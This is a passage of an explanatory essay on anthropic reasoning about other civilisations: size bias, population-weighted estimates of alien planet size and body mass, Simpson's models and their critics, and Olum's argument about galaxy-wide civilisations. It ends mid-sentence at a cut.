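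A population of a million needs twice as many births to sustain it if people live for 40 years rather than 80, so someone drawn from everyone ever born is more likely to belong to a short-lived species. If we draw only from people alive at one time, longer lives make up for fewer births and the factor is just $x$.

The formula requires a civilisation's mean population over its whole history, but Simpson uses our present population of 7 billion in his estimates. If our species is 200,000 years old and the average life has lasted 20 years, 100 billion births correspond to a mean population so far of only 10 million. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, explains that most people would see a population well above the mean because most people are born in centuries when the population is high, so you are likely to live in one.

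The mismatch disappears if we imagine drawing someone from everyone alive at one time, and take each civilisation's size to be its population at that time. Our 7 billion is then the right number to use, and we are estimating the current populations of other existing civilisations.

### Long-lived civilisations are over-represented

Those civilisations are already a biased sample of all that ever arise. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares them to the trees in an old forest. Trees that live for over 1,000 years might be 1% of all that ever grow there, but 10% of the ones a visitor sees.

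They assume that the lifetimes of technological intelligences follow an exponential distribution, which holds if the risk of extinction is constant, and that the chance of detecting one is proportional to its lifetime. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean $\tau$, so by the identity for the member average, the mean lifetime of the detected ones is $\tau+\tau^2/\tau = 2\tau$. On average, we would find them halfway through their lives, at age $\tau$.

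Nobody knows $\tau$, so Kipping and colleagues average over its possible values up to some maximum, using only how long our own technological civilisation has lasted so far. If the maximum is more than about 2.7 times our present age, first contact is more likely to be with an older civilisation than a younger one. They chose the exponential distribution for its simplicity, but it also roughly fits the lifetimes of biological families in the fossil record and of past human civilisations, which lasted 336 years on average.

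*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024) uses the term "lifespan bias" for the greater chance that a longer-lived civilisation will overlap a given window of time. A civilisation that lasts $L$ years overlaps a window of $w$ years if it begins during the window or less than $L$ years before it, so its chance of appearing is proportional to $L+w$. The bias is strongest in a snapshot, where $w$ is zero and a civilisation that lasts 10,000 years is 100 times as likely to appear as one that lasts 100. If the window is 10,000 years wide, the longer-lived civilisation is only about twice as likely to appear.

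Tsumura (2026), in *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks*, models civilisations that listen for one another's signals for as long as they exist. All of them last for the same time $L$, so there is no bias towards long-lived ones. But a civilisation listening for $L$ years can hear any other whose signals begin to arrive within a period of $2L$, so over its lifetime it hears on average twice as many civilisations as are within range at any one time. The total number that ever exist can be far greater. If civilisations last 10,000 years and have been appearing at a steady rate for 10 billion years, a million have died out for each one that exists now.

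The strength of the bias depends on how much lifetimes differ. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, simulated the signs of technology that civilisations might leave around the Galaxy and found that only the longest-lasting signs were likely to be detected. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, showed that this result depends on the assumed distribution of durations. In their model, durations $L$ range from one year to a billion years, with frequency proportional to $L^{-\alpha}$.

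With $\alpha=1.5$, their formulas imply that 95% of all signals last less than about 400 years, but 95% of detected signals last less than about 900 million years. With $\alpha=3$, the two limits are 4.5 years and 20 years. The chance of detecting a signal is proportional to its duration in both cases, but with $\alpha=3$ there are so few long signals that this weighting has little effect. Balbi and Grimaldi think the steeper distributions are reasonable for signals that take energy to maintain. An exponent above 2 also follows from one version of "Lindy's law", the rule that a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its age.

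The first civilisation we detect may not be typical of those that exist now, either. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, though giants make up less than 1% of stars. Doubling a source's luminosity increases the volume of space in which we can see it by a factor of $2^{3/2}$, or about 2.8. If civilisations spend a millionth of their time in a "loud" phase, most detections will be of loud phases if these are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones. A detected civilisation would then be a sample weighted by brightness, and it might be destroying itself. We would have to correct for this weighting separately before using the detection to check an estimate of the typical population.

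### What our own population shows without a model

Suppose that we know nothing about the distribution of populations. Our own still puts an upper limit on the group average.

Suppose $G$ civilisations have an average of $\mu$ people each, so there are $G\mu$ people in all. At most $G$ civilisations have $\mu/k$ people or fewer, so together these hold at most $G\mu/k$ people, or $1/k$ of the total. A randomly drawn person therefore has at most a $1/k$ chance of living in a civilisation that small.

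The result also follows from the size-biased mean of $1/n$, which is $1/\mu$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a $1/k$ chance of being $k$ or more times its mean. Applied to $1/n$, this gives

$$P^*\!\left(n\le\frac{\mu}{k}\right)=P^*\!\left(\frac1n\ge\frac{k}{\mu}\right)\le\frac1k.$$

With $k=20$, the chance of being in a civilisation with a twentieth of the average population or less is at most 5%. So we can say with 95% confidence that the average civilisation has at most 20 times our population, or 140 billion people. This confidence level means that if all observers said the average civilisation was at most 20 times the size of their own, at least 95% of them would be right.

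In the department with courses of 80, 15 and 5 students, the seminar has 15% of the average enrolment. Under the rule, at most 15% of students can be in a class that small, and the true figure is 5%. No stricter limit holds without further assumptions, because some distributions come arbitrarily close to this one. If a million civilisations had 7 billion people each, and one more had 19 times their combined population, the average would be almost exactly 140 billion. The smaller civilisations would then each have about 5% of the average population, and 5% of people would live in them.

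A similar argument works for the median civilisation. At least half of all civilisations are at or above the median population, and the rest are below it. People in civilisations with at most $1/k$ of the median population are therefore at most $1/(k+1)$ of everyone. With $k=19$ this is 5%, so the median civilisation has at most 19 times our population, again with 95% confidence. With $k=1$ the argument gives an even chance that the median civilisation is no larger than ours, which is all we can get from Gott's claim without knowing how widely populations vary.

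The average and the median have no comparable lower limit. Suppose that for every civilisation of 7 billion there are a million civilisations of 1,000 people. The small ones contain a billion people in total, so seven out of eight observers still live in a civilisation of 7 billion. But the average civilisation has about 8,000 people and the median one has 1,000. An observer who sees 7 billion people can't tell this universe from one in which every civilisation has 7 billion.

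### A loaded die

Simpson uses a loaded die to explain how a single observation can be evidence about the other civilisations. Suppose you roll a die once without knowing what numbers are on it. If the die is fair, you can't infer from the result whether the other faces are higher or lower. But if the chance of each face is proportional to its number, the others are probably lower than the one you rolled, or not much higher.

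If the faces are numbered 1 to 6, the loaded die lands on 6 with probability 6/21, or 29%. Your roll is higher than a randomly chosen other face two times in three, compared with one time in two for a fair die. If the faces are 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the loaded die lands on the highest face 90% of the time, and your roll is higher than a randomly chosen other face 98% of the time. So if the faces are similar, your roll is a reasonable guide to the rest, but if they are very different, you have almost certainly rolled one of the largest.

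A fair draw of one civilisation gives a lower limit on the average population, because populations can't be negative. If someone picked a civilisation fairly and found 7 billion people, Markov's inequality would give 95% confidence that the average was at least a twentieth of that, or 350 million. But the draw would set no upper limit, because a few enormous civilisations could raise the average without much chance of being picked. A draw of individuals would probably pick someone from one of these civilisations, since most people would live in them.

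### The lognormal rule

To get an estimate rather than a limit, we need to assume a distribution of populations. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the population follows a normal distribution. A lognormal arises when a quantity is the product of many independent factors. Simpson calculates population by multiplying the available area by the energy reaching each unit of area and the species' efficiency in using that energy, then dividing by the energy each individual needs.

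Write $y=\ln n$, and let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of $y$ when each civilisation counts once. Weighting by size multiplies the bell curve by $n$, which is $e^y$. Completing the square gives

$$e^{y}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}\right)=e^{m+s^2/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-m-s^2)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The constant in front drops out when we make the probabilities add up to 1, leaving a bell curve of the same width, centred on $m+s^2$ instead of $m$. The size-biased distribution is therefore also lognormal, with every population multiplied by $e^{s^2}$. Arratia and Goldstein reach the same rule by size-biasing the factors in a product of many independent factors one at a time.

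In particular, the median individual's civilisation is $e^{s^2}$ times as large as the median civilisation. The group average lies between them, at $e^{s^2/2}$ times the median. If we suppose that our 7 billion is exactly what the median individual sees, we get these figures:

| $s$ | About two thirds of civilisations are within this factor of the median | Median civilisation | Average civilisation | Share of civilisations larger than ours |
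|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 billion | 4.2 billion | 16% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 130 million | 950 million | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 14 million | 310 million | 0.6% |
| 3 | 20 | 860,000 | 78 million | 0.13% |

The estimate of the median civilisation size falls by a factor of about 3,000 between the first row and the last, because it depends exponentially on $s^2$. We can't determine which row is right from our population, because for any $s$ there is some median civilisation size that would put the median individual in a civilisation of exactly 7 billion.

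The rule works well for countries. Pakistan's population is about 35 times that of Slovakia, the other median in Simpson's ranking, and this ratio corresponds to an $s$ of 1.9. A lognormal with that spread predicts that 97% of people live in a country larger than the median, and the true figure is over 98%. It also predicts that the average country has 32 million people, and the actual average is about 31 million (a little over 7 billion people in 233 states). If civilisations varied in size as much as countries do, the median civilisation would have about 200 million people.

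Countries share a planet, a species and most of their technology, which suggests that civilisations vary more in population than countries do. The four factors in Simpson's formula for population give some idea of what a given $s$ requires. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up, so an $s$ of 1 for each factor would give the population an $s$ of 2. However, $s$ would be small if we defined a civilisation so narrowly that only planets much like ours qualified.

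Even if we knew $s$, a single observation would leave a wide range of possible sizes, because we may not be the median individual. If $s$ is 2, the central 95% of observers live in civilisations between a fiftieth and 50 times the size of the median individual's. The median civilisation could then have anywhere from 2.5 million to 6.5 billion people.

The lognormal gives a much tighter upper limit than we had without a model. The chance that a random observer's civilisation has less than $1/c$ of the median population is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-(s+\ln c/s)$. This chance is greatest when $s=\sqrt{\ln c}$, and setting that maximum to 5% gives a $c$ of about 2. So whatever the spread, we can be 95% confident that the median civilisation has at most about twice our population, compared with 19 times for an arbitrary distribution. There is still no lower limit,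 because $s$ could be arbitrarily large.

### Simpson's 15 million

In *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*, Simpson illustrates how large the bias can be with an example in which the typical civilisation has 15 million people and the median individual belongs to one of 7 billion, like ours. If the populations are lognormal, the ratio of 467 between these two figures corresponds to an $s$ of about 2.5.

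Ruhmkorff and Jiang (2019), in *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials*, accept that a typical civilisation probably has fewer people than ours, but reject such precise figures because they depend on arbitrary assumptions about the spread. They also note that 15 million is at the top of the range of estimates for the human population 12,000 years ago, before large-scale agriculture. By then people had settled most of the earth and could wonder about other worlds, which is all that Simpson requires of an "advanced civilisation". A typical civilisation might therefore resemble humanity without farming rather than a smaller industrial society.

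They also object to Simpson's definition because civilisations that spread over several planets, overlap with others or have no clear boundary are hard to count as single populations on a host planet. Leaving them out biases the estimate towards small civilisations. Simpson could reply that the estimate covers only civilisations confined to one planet, but then it would not be an estimate for civilisations in general.

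Simpson's other paper, *Apocalypse Now?*, shows how much the assumptions matter. It uses three models of the distribution of populations, all adjusted so that the median individual lives among 7 billion people:

| Model | Share of civilisations above 7 billion | Median civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto (a power law with a minimum of 4,000 people) | about 1 in a million | about 8,000 |
| Lognormal | about 1 in 10,000 | about 7,000 |
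| Two lognormal peaks | about 1 in 1,000 | under 1 million |

Simpson gives the shares and states that the median is below a million in every case. The more precise medians follow from the models. The Pareto distribution is fully determined by the 7 billion and the minimum of 4,000, which Simpson takes from estimates of the smallest viable population. For the lognormal, a share of 1 in 10,000 implies an $s$ of about 3.7. Because the share is given only to an order of magnitude, the median could be several times larger or smaller than 7,000.

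Simpson published two lognormal examples in 2016, both fitted to our population of 7 billion. The median civilisation has 15 million people in one and about 7,000 in the other. The only difference that matters is the spread, which is about 2.5 in the first and 3.7 in the second. Simpson remarks that each of the three models has a high likelihood because each was adjusted to fit our population. For the same reason, our population can't help us choose between them.

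Simpson uses the models to suggest why we haven't heard from other civilisations. If most have less than a million people, few will have the resources for a large space programme. When Simpson wrote, every country that had launched people into space had over 100 million inhabitants and could draw on technology from the rest of the world. The explanation would be reasonable if the typical civilisation were that small, but its small size follows from the spread in population that the models assume. With an $s$ of 1, the typical civilisation has 2.6 billion people and would have the resources for a space programme.

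The model with two peaks raises a problem that a better estimate of $s$ would not solve. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand has 7 billion people and the others have a million each. Then seven in eight observers live in the large civilisations. If the others have only 10,000 people each, nearly all observers do. The median civilisation is 100 times smaller in the second case, yet the typical observer lives in a civilisation of 7 billion in both. Two peaks might arise if, for example, most intelligent species never took up farming and the few that did grew enormously.

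The median also depends on which small populations count as civilisations. A species of 7,000 could hardly have colonised most of a planet, so it would fail the definition in *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*. Excluding all such species would raise the median greatly but remove almost no observers. In the universe with a million civilisations of 1,000 people for each one of 7 billion, requiring at least 2,000 members would raise the median from 1,000 to 7 billion.

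## Inferring planet size and body mass from population

Simpson's best-known conclusions are about planet size and body mass. If larger planets support more people, most observers live on planets larger than the typical inhabited one, so the Earth is probably larger than most inhabited planets. If heavier species are less numerous, most observers belong to light species, so aliens are probably heavier than we are. In both cases, the bias towards larger populations also biases a trait correlated with population.

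### Any trait that goes with population

A trait positively correlated with population has a higher average over individuals than over civilisations, as in the generalised friendship paradox. *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (Simpson, 2016) proves this for any distribution of populations.

Suppose that half of all inhabited planets are large and half are small, and that the large ones have four times as many people on average. Then four out of five observers live on a large planet. This is true whether the large planets have equal populations or one of them holds nearly all of their people. Simpson gave this example in reply to a critic worried about the unknown distribution of populations. It is a good reply because we can make inferences about a trait from how the average population changes with it and how much it varies among civilisations, without knowing that distribution.

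A trait can be common among observers because many civilisations have it or because a few populous ones do. The sun is a G-type star, although small red stars called M dwarfs are far more common. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, conclude that the sun's type is evidence about numbers of individuals, and that G stars might produce more individuals rather than more civilisations. If both kinds of star had the same number of civilisations, but those around G stars were ten times as populous, ten observers in eleven would orbit a G star.

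### The radius of another inhabited planet

Simpson (2015), in *The Nature of Inhabited Planets and their Inhabitants*, an early version of *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*, assumes that average population density is the same on planets of every size. Population is then proportional to surface area, and so to the square of the radius. He also assumes that the radii of inhabited planets follow a lognormal distribution. His only datum is the Earth's radius, from which he aims to find an upper limit for the radius of another inhabited planet, such as the nearest one.

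Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the radius, counting each inhabited planet once. By the lognormal rule, weighting planets by $r^\alpha$ multiplies the median radius by $e^{\alpha s^2}$. Here $\alpha$ is 2, so the median observer's planet has $e^{2s^2}$ times the radius of the median inhabited planet.

We don't know the median radius, but it cancels when we compare the two planets. The logarithm of the Earth's radius is the log of the median, plus $2s^2$, plus a random deviation of size $s$. The logarithm of the other planet's radius is the log of the median plus its own deviation of size $s$. Subtracting one from the other gives

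$$\ln\frac{r}{r_{\text{Earth}}}\sim \mathcal N\!\left(-2s^2,\;2s^2\right),$$

a normal distribution with mean $-2s^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$. The 95% upper limit on the other planet's radius is therefore $e^{2.33s-2s^2}$ times the Earth's.

| Spread $s$ | Radius of the median inhabited planet | Volume of the median observer's planet ÷ volume of the median inhabited planet | Chance that the other planet is larger than the Earth | 95% upper limit on its radius |
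|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 1.02 | 47% | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.27 | 39% | 1.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 2.6 | 29% | 1.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 47 | 13% | 1.79 |

Radii are in units of the Earth's radius, and the second column is calculated by assuming that the median observer's planet is the size of the Earth. As the spread grows, the typical planet gets smaller but individual planets vary more, so the upper limit rises and then falls slightly.

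Nobody knows $s$, so Simpson averages over a range of values, giving equal weight to equal proportional steps (0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as 0.2 to 0.4). He publishes three limits:

- 1.2 Earth radii if $s$ is between 0.05 and 0.2. This is the figure in the paper's abstract.
- 0.9 if $s$ is between 0.2 and 0.8.
- 1.4 if $s$ is between 0.2 and 0.8 and no inhabited planet has less than half the Earth's radius, since a smaller one might not hold enough atmosphere for a water cycle.

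The first is close to the formula's value of 1.26. The second doesn't follow from the model as he describes it. For every spread between 0.2 and 0.8 the limit is at least 1.47, and averaging over the spreads can't bring it below that. The averaged limit is about 1.7, or about 1.9 if we exclude the smallest planets. Even if we knew that the median observer's planet was exactly the Earth's size, the limits for these spreads would lie between 1.04 and 1.40. On the same assumptions, the chance that the other planet's radius is below 0.9 is about 65%, not 95%. So the Earth is probably larger than its nearest inhabited neighbour, but there is about an 8% chance that the neighbour's radius is more than 1.5 times the Earth's.

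In the published paper's example with a spread of 0.4, the typical host planet is about half the Earth's size and the typical observer's planet is over five times the median. The lognormal rule gives a factor of 1.38 in radius and 2.6 in volume, so the median host planet has 38% of the Earth's volume. "Half" fits if "typical" refers to the mean radius, which is 0.79 of the Earth's, or about 5,000 km, and gives a planet with 49% of the Earth's volume. "Over five times" fits if we divide the mean volume that observers see by the volume of the median planet, which gives 5.4. But this compares a mean with a median. If we count each inhabited planet once, the mean volume is already 2.05 times the median, so size bias contributes only the remaining factor of 2.6.

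The direction of the inference depends on $\alpha$ being positive, and Simpson's work on oceans gives some reason to doubt that it is. In the model in *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds*, larger planets have more surface area but are also more prone to flooding, because the volume of water grows faster than the capacity of the basins that hold it. The population of a land-dwelling species might then rise more slowly than area, or even fall. If it fell, we should expect other inhabited planets to be larger than ours. Simpson also considers a model in which heavier planets store more of their water in the mantle and keep large areas of land, so the sign of $\alpha$ depends partly on unsettled geology.

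### The body mass of another intelligent species

Under Kleiber's law, an animal's resting energy use rises with the 3/4 power of its mass, so a fixed supply of food supports a population proportional to mass to the power −3/4. Lifespan rises roughly with the 1/4 power of mass. For a draw from everyone ever born, the weight is population divided by lifespan, which Simpson therefore takes to be inversely proportional to mass.

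With $\alpha=-1$, members of the median species are $e^{s^2}$ times as heavy as members of the median observer's species, where $s$ is now the spread in the logarithm of body mass. If members of the median observer's species weigh 70 kg, as Simpson assumes humans do, members of the median species weigh about 90 kg when $s$ is 0.5, 190 kg when $s$ is 1, 3.8 tonnes when $s$ is 2 and 570 tonnes when $s$ is 3.

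Simpson averages over spreads from 0.5 to 3 and gets a median of 314 kg. The lower end is the spread among the seven species of great ape, since he thinks it would be very surprising if intelligent species on different planets varied less than closely related species on Earth. He chose the upper end to avoid greatly exceeding the variation among species on Earth.

This calculation does work out, and the answer has a simple form. If the range of spreads runs from $a$ to $b$, and equal proportional steps get equal weight, the median is exactly

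$$70\,e^{ab}\text{ kg}.$$

This is because half the weight falls on spreads below $\sqrt{ab}$ and half above it, and their effects balance at the median. With $a=0.5$ and $b=3$, the product is 1.5 and the median is 314 kg. The same method reproduces Simpson's 95% lower limit of 25 kg.

Simpson's figure of about 314 kg is a midpoint rather than a prediction of what aliens should weigh, so an alien species is as likely to be heavier than this as lighter. Howell's *Aliens May Be Polar Bear-Sized* quotes him comparing it to a bookmaker's handicap, which aims to give both teams an even chance. In a statement from the Institute of Cosmos Sciences at the University of Barcelona (ICCUB), Simpson says that we are probably "the ants among intelligent species". The chance that an alien species is heavier than us is about 81%, ranging from 64% for the smallest spread to 98% for the largest.

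That description requires a wide spread, and it also depends on whom we sample. If we sample from everyone alive at one time instead of everyone ever born, lifespan no longer affects the sampling weight, which becomes mass to the power −3/4, and the median falls to about 216 kg.

### Ruhmkorff and Jiang's objections

Ruhmkorff and Jiang agree with Simpson that a typical civilisation probably has a smaller planet and heavier members than ours, but they object to his numbers on four grounds.

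Simpson's calculation of body mass depends on how a civilisation is defined. It excludes civilisations that spread over several planets or have no clear boundary, and it assumes that each civilisation consists of a single species. Human culture may once have included several species of the genus *Homo*, and some civilisations may contain non-biological observers. Restricting the claim to single biological species would again favour less populous civilisations. Ruhmkorff and Jiang would rather take all intelligent observers as the reference class, without sorting them into civilisations.

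Another objection is that planet size and body mass may have only minor effects on population. Less than 15% of the Earth's surface is habitable by humans. Raising that share from 15% to 20% would increase the habitable area by a third, while a 5% larger radius would increase it by only about 10%. Farming, antibiotics and diet also affect population. Ruhmkorff and Jiang cite an estimate that existing cropland could feed 4 billion more people if we stopped using it for meat and biofuels. A civilisation could therefore have a much smaller population than ours without its members being as large as bears.

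Simpson answers that other causes of population don't affect the result as long as they are uncorrelated with the trait. This is correct, since only the average population at each value of the trait enters the weighting. But Ruhmkorff and Jiang argue that farming is correlated with planet size, because larger planets offer more chances for domesticable plants and animals to evolve and more large, connected regions across which farming can spread. If so, population would rise faster than area, and Simpson's estimate of planet size would understate the bias. If population rose with the cube of the radius, for example, the factor of 1.38 for a spread of 0.4 would become 1.62.

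The third objection, from Ruhmkorff and Jiang, is that Simpson equivocates, using our modern population to estimate the populations of other civilisations but converting these into body masses with a relation that holds only for our ancestors. Biologists established this relation between body mass and population density for wild animals, and humans fit it only as hunter-gatherers. Ruhmkorff and Jiang put the human population of 12,000 years ago at 2.43 million, or about one person for every 26 square kilometres of habitable land. The modern figure is about 119 people per square kilometre. By the relation they use, a mammal living at that density should weigh about 170 grams.

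This doesn't quite describe the calculation of the 314 kg, which uses our mass, the exponent and the range of spreads, but not our population. A narrower worry is that the exponent has to hold among intelligent species, many of which may farm. If farming multiplies population by the same average factor at every body mass, the exponent is unchanged. That is plausible, because larger bodies still need more food when a species farms, but the data on wild animals can't confirm it.

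Ruhmkorff and Jiang add that 70 kg is the average for modern Europeans. The world average is 62 kg, and the Hadza, a group of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, average 47 kg. The estimate of the median alien's mass is proportional to the human average we use, so these two figures would reduce it to 278 kg and 211 kg.

*Imagine a spherical alien…* (2015), a blog post by a biologist, uses our high population density to argue for smaller aliens. Humans are unusually numerous for their size, so we may be at the heavy end of the populous species, in which case the average alien would be lighter. However, our numbers could equally be due to something other than body mass, such as farming. We may then be unusual in how we get food, but observers would still be more likely to belong to light species, because heavier species tend to be less numerous.

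### How much the prior decides

The last of the four objections is that the numbers depend on arbitrary choices of the spread. The formula for the median makes this easy to see, because $a$ and $b$ are both choices that Simpson made before using any data about humans:

| Range of spreads | Median species |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 3 | 148 kg |
| 0.5 to 2 | 190 kg |
| 0.5 to 3 | 314 kg |
| 0.5 to 4 | 517 kg |

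The only input from human data is the 70 kg body mass. Ruhmkorff and Jiang don't mind that Simpson tried arbitrary ranges, but they object to publicising a single figure without making clear how much it depends on those ranges.

Other critics similarly argued, more broadly, that with one observation the likelihood is only weakly informative, so the resulting distribution is centred near the Earth or near humans and takes its shape from the prior. One critic first thought that the paper had no prior, but withdrew this objection when Simpson pointed to the prior. Simpson replied that the paper states its priors and shows how the limits change with them, and that a single biased observation can be informative, as a roll of a loaded die is.

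For any spread greater than zero, the weighting makes it more likely than not that the next species is heavier than us, but how much heavier depends almost entirely on the size of the spread.

Critics also asked why Simpson didn't use Mars, which is near enough to the sun to count as potentially habitable but has no intelligent life. He answered that very few planets of any size are likely to have intelligent life, so we learn almost nothing from finding one without it. We also don't know how common planets smaller than the Earth are, so we can't work out what fraction of them is inhabited.

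### Why the argument about oceans is different

Simpson also argues that most habitable planets are almost entirely covered by water. The main step of this argument would work even if every civilisation had the same number of people.

He measures a planet's water by its "basin saturation", the volume of surface water divided by the volume needed to cover half the surface. The Earth's value is about 4. Above about 10, water covers nearly everything and a land-dwelling species like ours could not exist, so the distribution for planets with observers like us is cut off there. If most planets are above this limit, the few below it will mostly be close to it, as the Earth is.

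Suppose saturation is lognormal with a spread of 1, Simpson's estimate. If the median planet has a saturation of 100, only about 1% of planets are below 10, but 94% of these are between 4 and 10. If the median is 1, about 99% are below 10, and only 7% of these are between 4 and 10. Our planet's saturation of 4 therefore favours the wetter universe. Simpson compares this to seeing spilled coffee granules on a kitchen worktop. If a granule picked at random is within 0.1 mm of the edge, most of the coffee probably fell on the floor.

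Size bias applies to any trait that is correlated with population, wherever our own value lies. Truncation doesn't require that correlation, but it applies only if observers can't exist beyond some limit and our own value is close to it. Ruhmkorff and Jiang note that Simpson also applies truncation to how long planets stay habitable. The Earth may have taken little more than the minimum time needed to produce intelligent life, which suggests that most habitable planets don't stay habitable long enough.

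Simpson's full model of the oceans does include population. He weights each planet by the square of its habitable land area, with one factor of area because more land gives intelligence more chances to evolve, and the other because more land supports more people. But he reports that using the area instead of its square makes no significant difference, so the result doesn't depend on group size. In this model, the Earth's ocean coverage is about six times as probable with the selection effect as without it, and there is a 95% probability that most habitable planets are more than 90% ocean.

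The weighting by land is uncertain. Kipping (2026), in *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?*, compares four hypotheses about how a planet's chance of producing observers depends on its share of land, which is 29% for the Earth. The Earth's value is 2.4 times as probable if more ocean makes observers more likely as it is if more land does, and slightly more probable still if an even mix is best. None of the comparisons reaches the factor of ten that Kipping requires for strong evidence. He also questions whether more land leads to more diverse life, and asks why only observers who live on land should count.

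Simpson sets aside ocean-dwelling observers because of group size. Land-dwelling and ocean-dwelling observers are unlikely to be equally numerous, so one group probably far outnumbers the other, and we are probably in the larger one. Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, reach a compatible conclusion by counting technological intelligences instead of individuals. Ocean worlds seem to be common, so if land and sea were equally suitable, the odds of such an intelligence arising on land might be only 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. To avoid treating humans as a rare exception, they suggest that intelligence emerges much less often in oceans, that oceans stay suitable for a much shorter time, or that only a small fraction of ocean worlds have the right conditions.

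## The prediction that we should belong to a galaxy-wide civilisation

Simpson uses the size of our own civilisation to infer what the others are like. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum works in the other direction, estimating the sizes of other civilisations and concluding that a randomly drawn observer would almost certainly not live in one like ours.

Many stars like the sun formed billions of years before it did, so some civilisations could be billions of years older than ours. Estimates of the time needed to colonise a galaxy are typically much less than a billion years. Our galaxy has about $10^{11}$ stars. If 1% of them have a suitable planet, and each planet holds $10^{10}$ people, roughly the Earth's present population, a galaxy-wide civilisation would have $10^{19}$ members.

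Olum supposes that 10% of existing civilisations have reached this size and that the other 90% are like ours. He considers this cautious, because a civilisation probably spends only a short time at our stage before it dies out or spreads. The share of observers who live in small civilisations is then

$$\frac{0.9\times 10^{10}}{0.9\times 10^{10}+0.1\times 10^{19}}\approx 9\times 10^{-9},$$

or about one in $10^8$. The limit from a single observation gives almost the same figure. The average civilisation has about $10^{18}$ members, which is $10^8$ times as many as ours, so at most one observer in $10^8$ can live in a civilisation as small as ours.

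Olum's reason for thinking that large civilisations exist at all comes from inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded enormously fast. In most versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere and produces infinite space. Anything the laws of physics allow then happens somewhere, including the colonisation of a galaxy. (To avoid drawing at random from an infinite population, Olum takes the proportions within a very large sphere and lets the sphere grow.)

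### The largest groups hold nearly everyone

In Olum's example, the median civilisation has $10^{10}$ members, the average size is $10^{18}$, and the median individual belongs to a civilisation with $10^{19}$. The average isn't close to the size of either the small civilisations or the large ones. It is a tenth of the size of the large ones, and would hardly change if every small civilisation doubled in size or lost all its members.

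Adding a few even larger civilisations changes the picture again. Olum estimates that, in the extreme case, a civilisation could fill about $10^7$ large galaxies. Suppose that one in a million does so:

| Kind of civilisation | Share of civilisations | Members of each | Share of observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like ours | 90% | $10^{10}$ | about 1 in $10^{10}$ |
| One galaxy | about 10% | $10^{19}$ | 1% |
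| Ten million galaxies | 1 in a million | $10^{26}$ | 99% |

The rarest kind of civilisation now contains nearly everyone, and the average has risen a hundredfold to about $10^{20}$. Civilisations could also support more people around each star. An earthlike planet absorbs only about a billionth of its star's energy, so a civilisation that used most of the star's energy might support $10^9$ times as many.

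Whether most people live in the largest civilisations depends on how quickly civilisations become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that the share of civilisations in each tenfold range of sizes (1 to 10 billion people, 10 to 100 billion and so on) is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the size. The number of people in each range is then proportional to $n^{1-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, every range contains the same number of people. If $\beta$ is 1/2, civilisations of $10^{19}$ people are about 32,000 times rarer than those of $10^{10}$ but contain about 32,000 times as many people in total. Most people live in small civilisations only if $\beta$ is above 1, so that a tenfold increase in size makes civilisations more than ten times rarer.

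### How rare would large civilisations have to be?

One way out is to give up the belief that large civilisations are common. With Olum's two sizes, the share of observers in small civilisations depends on the share of civilisations that are galaxy-wide:

| Galaxy-wide civilisations | Observers in small civilisations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 110 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
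| 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 in 11 |

Gott saw this consequence in 1993. He wrote that if a "supercivilisation" can have infinitely many observers, the fraction of ordinary civilisations that become one must go to zero.

Olum accepts that a civilisation might decide not to grow, or might destroy itself through nuclear war or a technological mistake, but finds it hard to imagine that all but one in a billion stay small. The doomsday argument, which uses birth order to predict that civilisations die out early, might give us reason to think nearly all of them are short-lived, but it would not explain why.

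If colonising other stars were impossible, that alone would keep every civilisation small. Olum thinks that foreseeable technology would be enough, but concedes that some unknown obstacle might prevent it. He finds a combination of several causes most reasonable. Perhaps only 10% of civilisations survive the danger of nuclear war, 10% of those survive nanotechnology, 10% of those still consist of separate individuals, and 10% of those choose to colonise their galaxy. These four factors give the table's second row, where one observer in 100,000 lives in a small civilisation. It would take nine such factors for one observer in two to live in a small civilisation. Olum calls this "somewhat of a stretch", especially since civilisations that fill many galaxies would make the problem worse.

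A small universe might contain no large civilisations even if civilisations often become large. If each has a 10% chance of being large, there is a 35% chance that ten civilisations will all be small. But this explanation requires the whole universe to contain only about ten civilisations. Olum considers this unattractive because even versions of inflation that produce a finite universe usually make it much larger than the part we can see.

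Another reply, in *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies*, is that inflation is irrelevant because only our own galaxy matters for the spread of civilisations. That would be a good answer to why no aliens have reached us. But Olum asks where most observers live, and observers in distant galaxies count towards the answer even if they can never come here.

### Not enough time yet

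In *Too Early?*, Ćirković objects to Olum's heading "Infinitesimally few civilizations become large". He thinks it should say that few "have become large so far".

The universe has become more hospitable over time. Planets like the Earth need elements heavier than helium, which stars had to make first. Gamma-ray bursts, explosions that could destroy life across much of a galaxy, were more frequent in the past. Ćirković represents these obstacles with a simple model in which the probability that a small civilisation has become large is

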